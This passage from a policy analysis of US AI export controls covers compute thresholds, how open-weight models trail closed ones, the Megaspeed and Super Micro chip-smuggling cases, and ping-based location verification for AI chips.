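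Comparing other pairs of models gives absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with an estimated eighth of the compute, which would imply that training became eight times more efficient in a month. It did not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year. Among models with similar training budgets, it found yearly capability gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale.

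The gains from better algorithms may not be available to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more at large scale. Part of the evidence is extrapolated, but if the paper is right, developers with small budgets have gained less than average, and thresholds aimed at small training runs go out of date more slowly.

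Automation could speed up algorithmic progress, which comes largely from ordinary research and engineering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that AI may take over much of that work relatively early. It concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or keep increasing the amount they monitor.

Some capable models already fall below the proposed thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a third of the GPT-4-sized threshold that Egan and Heim suggested, yet the model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. A customer renting 750 H100s, the limit under the remote-access rule, could perform that many operations in about seven months. Experiments would add to the total. With Egan and Heim's multiplier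 of two to four, the developer might exceed the GPT-4-sized threshold, provided it did all the work with one provider.

### Training across distant sites

A developer could also stay below a threshold by dividing one training run among several operators, but the distance between them would slow the training. Sending a 2,000-gigabyte copy of a trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit-a-second connection takes about 27 minutes. Chips that had to wait that long after every step would be idle almost all the time.

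The developer can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for hours before combining the copies. If the sites did this twice a day, sending the copies one way would take less than 4% of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing. The most uncertain part of the question is how much computing a frontier developer would lose this way.

Even a large loss of efficiency might be tolerable. In the earlier example, renting 700 H100s from each of ten operators gives 7,000 chips, which could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If scattered training wasted half of those operations, the rest would still be twice the compute used for GPT-4.

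Under the remote-access rule, BIS might treat the ten sites as linked and add up their chips. The link would be hard to prove, because each operator sees one customer with 700 chips and can't see the other nine rentals. An operator might notice regular 2,000-gigabyte transfers, but backups can look similar. The independent records body described earlier would be more useful, since it could add up the ten rentals.

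### Capability gained after the main training run

Developers can improve a finished model without repeating the expensive part of its training. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which cloud providers find hard to distinguish from deployment. A threshold on total operations would cover post-training only if the provider kept counting operations after the main training run.

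Users can also get better results by using more compute when they run a model, for instance by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. This may take very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent one eight-chip server for less than three days, and no proposed customer check would apply to such an order.

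Running a model for millions of people takes a great many chips for as long as the service lasts. The remote-access rule measures chip speed, so it counts chips used for deployment as well as training. Controls on compute can therefore limit how many copies of a dangerous model someone runs at once, even when they can't prevent a single copy from running.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

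Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model this way, its users no longer need a large provider or a training run. How long a capability takes to reach open models after first appearing in a closed one therefore limits what customer checks can do in practice.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching up to. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of hacking ability. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 on both general and hacking ability.

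| Test | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 to 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Leading laboratories also keep some of their best models private. On offensive hacking tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

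Even a lag of eight months is much shorter than the two years that the 10²⁶ threshold lasted in the example. If a regulator chose a sound threshold and enforced it on every American provider, a model with the same capability could still appear on a public website within a year. AISI points out that publication is irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, but no American rule required the delay.

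A few months' warning is still valuable because companies with early access to the closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an open equivalent. This is a good reason to monitor the most advanced models closely, even if the same capability later becomes widely available.

### Signs of growing or shrinking reach

Chinese developers' models in 2027 will be a useful test of the remote-access rule. If rented American chips matter as much as Tencent and Moonshot AI say, and BIS enforces the rule, Chinese models should fall further behind. A general lag of ten months or more on Epoch AI's measure would be good evidence that the rule covers computing the developers can't easily replace. If the lag stayed near four months, the developers would probably have made up the loss with domestic chips, smuggling or better algorithms. Release dates are irregular, so the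 comparison needs several models.

If Huawei produced several million H100-equivalents a year, American control over foreign data centres would matter much less. Even before that, Beijing could increase China's stock of AI computing power by about a fifth by admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

Among leading American AI laboratories, 52% of compute comes mostly from their own companies. If that share rose, customer checks would cover less frontier AI computing, unless Congress gave inspectors access to those companies' data centres.

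Estimates of the compute used to train the next strong open-weight models would show whether compute thresholds still work. If those models need more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold at that level could cover their successors too. If developers can match the leading models of a few months earlier with less than 10²⁵ operations, as Moonshot AI apparently did with Kimi K2.5, regulators would have to check far more customers or accept that they will miss such models.

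## Whether suppliers can identify the real customer

All these rules depend on somebody knowing who the customer is. A buyer can hide by putting other companies between itself and the supplier. If Nvidia's chips pass through a server maker and a reseller to a data-centre tenant that rents them out, each seller can truthfully name its own customer without knowing who uses the chips.

### Megaspeed

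Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud and one of Nvidia's cloud partners. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors, set it up in 2023 as an offshore unit, and that Megaspeed then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's AI chips. World Trade Scanner's repost of the investigation, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, adds that Megaspeed bought most of them through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker already under US sanctions. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti*. Reuters later found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to The Standard's *US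 DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

Serving Chinese customers from Malaysia was apparently lawful at the time, within the limits described earlier, but moving the chips to China required a licence. A company whose ultimate parent was Chinese would also have needed a licence to buy them. Megaspeed's owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A supplier that checked only Megaspeed's immediate parent would therefore have found no Chinese ownership.

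The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the US government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed this on 17 November 2026, five days after Jensen Huang (no relation) resigned from Nvidia over his ties to Alice Huang.

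In one of the early warnings, US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. A supplier can make the same comparison. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2 billion buys roughly 53,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, these chips need about 75 megawatts. The supplier can ask for the contracts that provide the power and call the data-centre owner to confirm them.

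These contracts can also change after the sale. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another cloud provider 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia once earmarked for Megaspeed. There may be an innocent explanation, but a supplier should ask where the chips meant for that site will go.

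### Shipments to an affiliate

Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited by the New York Times. The newspaper later reported that large shipments continued for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, these shipments included H200 and Blackwell chips and came from third parties or from Nvidia itself.

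Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. If so, Nvidia knew who the customer was and the government approved the sales anyway. Otherwise, Nvidia's "no sell" list had a basic flaw, because it blocked one company but not its affiliate. The joint statement does not mention Speedmatrix or any permission, so the public record does not show which account is right.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Neither US department has published what the June 2025 inspection found. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the Malaysian ministry disputes Megaspeed's account of its visits, saying they were routine monitoring and cleared nobody. Megaspeed has since hired a US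 law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. The count will be more persuasive if the firm works from the sellers' serial numbers and publishes the total.

On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and four other companies on the Entity List, with a presumption that it will deny them licences. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

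Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends US control to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for less powerful products.

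Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang as of early December 2026. They have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and such investigations can end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if Nvidia's checks were poor, because a seller that does few checks is less likely to find reasons for suspicion.

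### The other cases

According to the joint statement, six investigations since President Trump returned to office have led to charges against 17 defendants over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Some of the defendants may be acquitted.

The largest known case concerns servers from Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They allegedly used an outside company and false documents to sell the servers to unauthorised buyers, according to Head Topics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia*. Sales through intermediaries reportedly totalled $2.5 billion. If the allegations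 are true, more paperwork from the customer would have helped little, because Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, was part of the scheme. Someone outside the sales staff would have had to visit the buyer to detect the diversion.

Two criminal cases count against rules that treat an American address as a sign of low risk. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. He faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In the other case, Brian Raymond of Alabama was one of four men indicted in November 2025 over chips for China and Hong Kong. A Virginia AI cloud company that had just named him chief technology officer withdrew the offer, according to The Yeshiva World's *Feds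 Charge Four in Nvidia Chip Export Plot to China, Hong Kong*. The cloud company is not implicated.

Singapore has charged Li Ming, a Chinese citizen now on bail there, with making false statements to Super Micro about who was buying servers and where they would end up, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The Journal's sources say he also helped run Megaspeed. The charges do not name Megaspeed, and Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

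### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from court cases, trade records and traders' accounts, then adjust for smuggling that investigators have missed. That adjustment causes most of the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, given earlier, covers the whole period to the end of 2025.

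The prosecutions give a rough idea of how much smuggling the authorities find. At $300,000 a server, the Super Micro and San Gabriel Valley cases together involve about 9,300 servers, or 75,000 chips. That is 11% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, or 5% to 26% across its range. The share for these two cases may be lower, because the $2.5 billion covers sales through intermediaries and some of those servers may never have reached China. Including the other investigations would raise the share. Even at 26%, most smuggled chips arrived without leading to a known prosecution.

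### What banks have learned

Banks have decades of practice at identifying customers who lie and spend heavily on it, but much of the work produces nothing. The Bank Policy Institute, an American banks' trade group, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. Their software and staff raised about 16 million alerts, and the banks filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity from them. At the median bank, investigators followed up about 4% of the reports. At that rate, roughly one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up. The group has an interest in showing waste. Investigators also search old reports without contacting the bank, so the benefit is larger than this figure implies.

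Detection is poor too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered criminal money. The seizure rate doesn't count criminals who never try to launder money because they expect the bank to ask questions, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

In an experiment more directly relevant to front companies, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They asked for a company whose owner could stay hidden. International standards required the firms to ask for proof of identity. The results, published in 2014, showed that nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper documents and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the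 United States. Reminding firms of the standards made no difference.

A chip supplier that relies on company registers therefore depends on firms like these. Registers have since improved in some countries, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new requirement to tell it who owns them.

Chip suppliers can afford to investigate their largest customers more closely than banks can investigate most of theirs. A large bank has millions of customers and can spend only a few dollars on most of them, while a supplier may have a few hundred buyers that order on Megaspeed's scale. Spending $500,000 to investigate a $2 billion order adds 0.025% to the price, and would pay for accountants to trace the owners through several countries and engineers to visit every site. Chips also stay in one place for years, so an inspector can return and count them, whereas money can cross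 several borders in a day. The banks' record is therefore a good reason to doubt cheap automated checks on every small customer, but weaker evidence against close examination of the few large ones.

Banks have also failed after they identified the problem. The Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank handled about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. An employee warned managers in late 2013, but the business continued for about two more years.

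### Inspectors and host governments

BIS has few people to make these visits. Around 2024 it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The number of AI data centres has certainly grown since then, and BIS's staff may have too.

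A count does not require anyone to examine every chip. Suppose an operator bought 53,000 chips and has quietly sold 10% of them. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 serial numbers for a similar chance of detecting the loss. The operator must not know the numbers in advance, and the inspector has to switch the machines on, since smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers. If 60 large sites in the region each got two visits a year, and each visit took ten working days of an officer's time, including travel and reports, the work would occupy five or six officers full time. The shortage of inspectors is a serious weakness, but BIS could fix it cheaply for the largest sites.

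US agents cannot enter a foreign data centre without the consent of its operator or government, so they depend on cooperation, which Singapore provided in the Megaspeed case. Singapore also has its own reasons to act, and a fraud investigation it disclosed in 2025 began with an anonymous tip and was unconnected to any foreign request, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore's police are now investigating Megaspeed and six people, and examining whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went somewhere else.

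Malaysia began later, in July 2025, to require a permit for exporting, re-exporting or shipping high-performance American AI chips through the country. Getting one means disclosing the shipment to the trade ministry. Importing the chips requires no permit. The 200 shipments to Speedmatrix arrived in the 12 months to June 2025, so any chips that left again in that period would not have needed a permit, although a false customs declaration was already an offence. Malaysia could now subtract permitted exports from declared imports and ask each importer to show the remaining chips. Customs officers are doing something similar for Speedmatrix.

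The American and Malaysian governments seem to have shared little before the case became public. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that nobody had given the ministry evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, and Malaysiakini reported two or three days later that no foreign authority had made a formal request. By then the American investigation was about two years old. Besides penalising countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security may now list the foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Those threats might make a reluctant government investigate, but the American evidence could also have helped Malaysia to do so.

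### Ignorance and inaction

| Episode | Check most likely to have caught it | Who already had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's first large orders | Tracing its owners and comparing its power contracts with its orders | Anyone who knew that a Chinese company had founded it |
| Shipments to Speedmatrix after June 2025 | One limit for the whole corporate group | Nvidia and BIS |
| Super Micro servers | Surprise counts by an auditor independent of the sales staff | Nvidia, which had asked server makers to audit customers in the region |
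| Li Ming's alleged false statements | Contacting the named end user before delivery | Unclear |

Better checks on Megaspeed would have helped most in 2023, when it was a new company with Chinese origins and orders that few established operators could afford. A supplier could have learned all of this legally in a few weeks. The due diligence that BIS now expects of suppliers should make such checks routine. It would work less well against a convincing front with years of real business and a real data centre, which could pass every check and divert only part of each order.

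From the middle of 2025, the problem was delay by BIS, which better customer checks would not have shortened. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS had visited the company, and prosecutors were taking over. BIS still took another 17 months to put the group on the Entity List, and shipments to an affiliate reportedly continued for eight of those months. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) released a letter in which he asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, which it had been doing since 2024.

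BIS may have waited because a public listing can warn suspects and complicate a criminal case, and it can ruin a company that turns out to be innocent. The first reason is weak here, since the inspection and the interview had already warned Megaspeed. To reduce the second risk, BIS could have privately told suppliers that every shipment to the group needed a licence, then lifted the requirement if Megaspeed accounted for its chips. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced how the Commerce Department handled the case. Unless they or prosecutors publish the records, it will remain unclear whether officials were being careful, lacked evidence or chose not to interrupt a large customer's orders.

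## Whether a chip's location can be verified

Inspectors can count a data centre's chips only on the days they visit. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want a check that also works between visits, and many of them favour ping-based location verification, which sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because signals take time to travel, a chip that replies quickly must be close to the sender.

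### From delay to distance

The method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number to sign with its private key, as in the identity check described earlier, and times how long the signature takes to come back.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than:

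maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip could be anywhere within that distance, even in the next street if its connection is slow. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), co-published by GeoComply, which sells location technology, lists the usual causes of delay. Cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, busy networks hold up messages, and messages also have to cross the data centre's own network. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. A server can reduce the effect of congestion by pinging repeatedly and using the fastest reply, but a detour in the cable slows every reply.

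These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. Suppose an operator near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, has declared its chips to the US government. A server in Singapore gets a reply from one of the chips in 5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply through fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is not in China. A slow reply would be only weak evidence that it is, because the same delays could explain it.

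Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers are 1,200 kilometres apart, and a chip's round trips take 8 milliseconds to one and 7 to the other, the chip must be within 800 kilometres of the first and 700 of the second. Those two circles overlap in an area about 300 kilometres wide and 900 long, which a third server off to one side could shorten. GeoComply also wants the servers to ping one another to check their locations regularly.

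Slow connections also affect how many servers the system needs. The LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives the example of real connections that take six times as long per kilometre as ideal fibre. A rule that accepted only replies within 6 milliseconds would then work only for chips within 100 kilometres of a server, although the formula would allow 600. At that range, covering every country that imports AI chips could be prohibitively expensive. A longer time limit would require fewer servers but leave a larger area in which the chip could be.

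### The CSET study

The most detailed public assessment of the options is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, meaning roughly whether an outsider can confirm the result, whether the result is precise enough to use, whether it is hard to falsify, and whether the check is practical to repeat.

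In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the study's results. The study compared five categories of method. One of them, geolocation, has three main types.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The operator sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The operator shows the chips on camera | No |
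| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the operator's chips | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | The chip's location comes from GPS signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's location comes from the networks it connects to | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers measure the delay | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also preferred pings to GPS. GPS is much more precise, but its results are easier to falsify. For export controls, a rough location is more useful than an exact one if it is harder for the chip's owner to fake.

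The CSET researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, probably because every inspection needs another trip, while a ping costs almost nothing once the system exists. Pinging a million chips once a day takes about 12 pings a second.

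The simulations are good evidence of how the two methods rank but weaker evidence that pings would catch many smugglers, because nobody knows how smugglers would respond. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost", whereas IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software system could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Much of the cost would presumably come from updating chips, running secure servers in many countries and investigating alerts.

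CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip designer or data-centre operator could have a financial interest in the results. BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party would also have to keep a list of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and report any that were elsewhere. Without this list, a ping could place a chip in Thailand but not show whether it was supposed to be there.

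CSET proposes that BIS first let each responsible company choose any method that meets the four criteria, instead of requiring this design immediately. This would give industry time to test the methods. BIS could then require the ones that worked best or leave the choice open.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis by Mark Dalton, describes the technical design in more detail. The system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. Ordinary software, firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) or the hardware itself could sign a chip's reply. Software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but can't cover chips that customers already have. CSET chose firmware as the compromise. Some chips under export control lack the secure area that the design depends on, so they would need another method.

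### What CSET warns about

CSET also thinks the debate has paid too little attention to "significant shortcomings" that limit the system's effectiveness and net value. One difficulty it acknowledges is that chips can lose their connection. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a failed network link.

Suppose BIS pings a million exported chips daily and 0.1% fail to respond for innocent reasons. That would leave 1,000 unresponsive chips a day, far too many to investigate individually. BIS could reduce the number by giving owners time to explain, and could send its export control officers first to sites where large groups of chips have stopped responding. Pings would make these few officers more effective, but BIS would still need them to find out what had happened.

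Even a correct alert may come too late to recover the chip. US officials can't seize hardware in Shenzhen, and the ping system would not switch the chip off. Officials could trace the chip's last declared owner and stop that company's next order, so a few early alerts might prevent a much larger diversion. CSET sees these leads and the extra cost to smugglers as the main benefits. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling this would deter is "unknowable".

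The method also depends on keeping each chip's key secret. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy. Recognising one chip among millions, after years of wear and repairs, would be much harder.

### Demonstrations and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

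Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of ping-based verification on Nvidia H100s and expects it to identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also mentions H100 prototypes but claims a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A single server could achieve that precision only if the chip's reply came back within 0.8 milliseconds. Several servers could achieve it with slower replies, but only if the circles within which they place the chip overlapped in a small area. Country-level precision is the safer claim, and it is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre in Johor from another.

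Google may already use a similar system on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing a 2025 Reuters report, says two sources said Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them against theft. If they are right, the technology works at many sites when the chips' owner cooperates, but this is weaker evidence that it would work when the owner tries to defeat it.

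Nvidia has also developed its own location software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately. An Nvidia official said the software used communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate where a chip was. Installing it would be optional for customers.

The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The software can't change how the chips work. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the two newer generations get a cryptographic check that the hardware is authentic. Operators also use the free service to monitor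 temperature, power use and faults, so many have a reason to install it besides export controls.

Nvidia's chip tracking became less voluntary in November 2026. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to adopt it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, so that they could prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as applying to "some" overseas AI cloud providers. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

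Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by then, less than 2% of the roughly 6 million AI chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026 alone. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chip it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia could presumably enforce the requirement by withholding future chips, a serious threat while chips are scarce.

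Nvidia has not explained exactly how it would verify locations in those audits either. CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough, and Fleet Intelligence would have the same weakness if it relied mainly on locations that customers enter. Delays measured from independently run servers would be much better evidence.

Nvidia's system also differs from CSET's design in who runs it. Nvidia sells the chips, operates the service that receives the data and could lose a large customer by reporting a problem. It may report honestly anyway, because losing the government's trust could hurt it more than losing one customer. A certified third party would still be safer, and could also check chips from AMD and other designers.

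### Backdoors and new weaknesses

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Infobae, which cites an interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster said the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment.

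Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence on its own. But CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since released Fleet Intelligence. This is good evidence that Nvidia could build a system, though it doesn't answer the association's complaint that nobody has tested one on exported chips worldwide. CAIS Action Fund replies that opponents block deployment of the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that it won't work. CSET's testing period could settle whether it works if BIS published the error rates before imposing a requirement.

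The security objection is that a system for finding chips gives attackers new targets. Dalton argues that adding a network path to a chip's secure area would undermine the area's purpose, which is to protect data even from the computer around it. Attackers could also knock the landmark servers offline, and a network connected to every tracked chip would be valuable to a hostile government.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US group that opposes encryption backdoors, adds that the same chips run in American government systems and critical infrastructure, so a flaw in the tracking mechanism could reveal their location or help an attacker disrupt them. The group compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. Officials repeatedly said it was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at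 AT&T found a major flaw in the access mechanism.

CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip was built to let the government read private messages, while a location check reveals only which chip responded and roughly where it is. Leading AI chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, and cloud companies use this function to verify that nobody has tampered with a customer's work. Location checks could use the same function after a software update, and they would not need to read the customer's data or change the chip's speed.

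These replies work better against the Clipper comparison than against Dalton's argument. A location check doesn't need access to secrets, but its code can still contain mistakes. Changing firmware is also riskier than adding an ordinary program, because other security features may depend on the firmware. The added risk is probably small for a data centre that already sends Nvidia information about its chips. It is larger for an isolated military or government site, where any outside connection would be new. The June 2026 text of the Act would allow audits or company attestations instead of pings, so those sites would not have to connect.

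The kill-switch provision in the June text is narrower than a ban, although CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, says the Act prohibits kill switches. Critics have some reason to expect further demands. The 2025 Senate bill would have ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and Foster plans to propose operating licences next year. Location verification does not require either step.

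Independent security tests and public code would reduce the risk of hidden functions or mistakes. Anyone can inspect the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the customer's server, but this does not let them inspect Nvidia's cloud service. The program also sends Nvidia more information than a location check needs, such as power use, which could reveal when a cloud company's customer is training a model. A ping system needs little more than the signed reply and the delay.

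In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20. Days later, a senior US official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to improve chip tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, and when it introduced Fleet Intelligence, it said the chips had no remote off-switch or built-in physical trackers.

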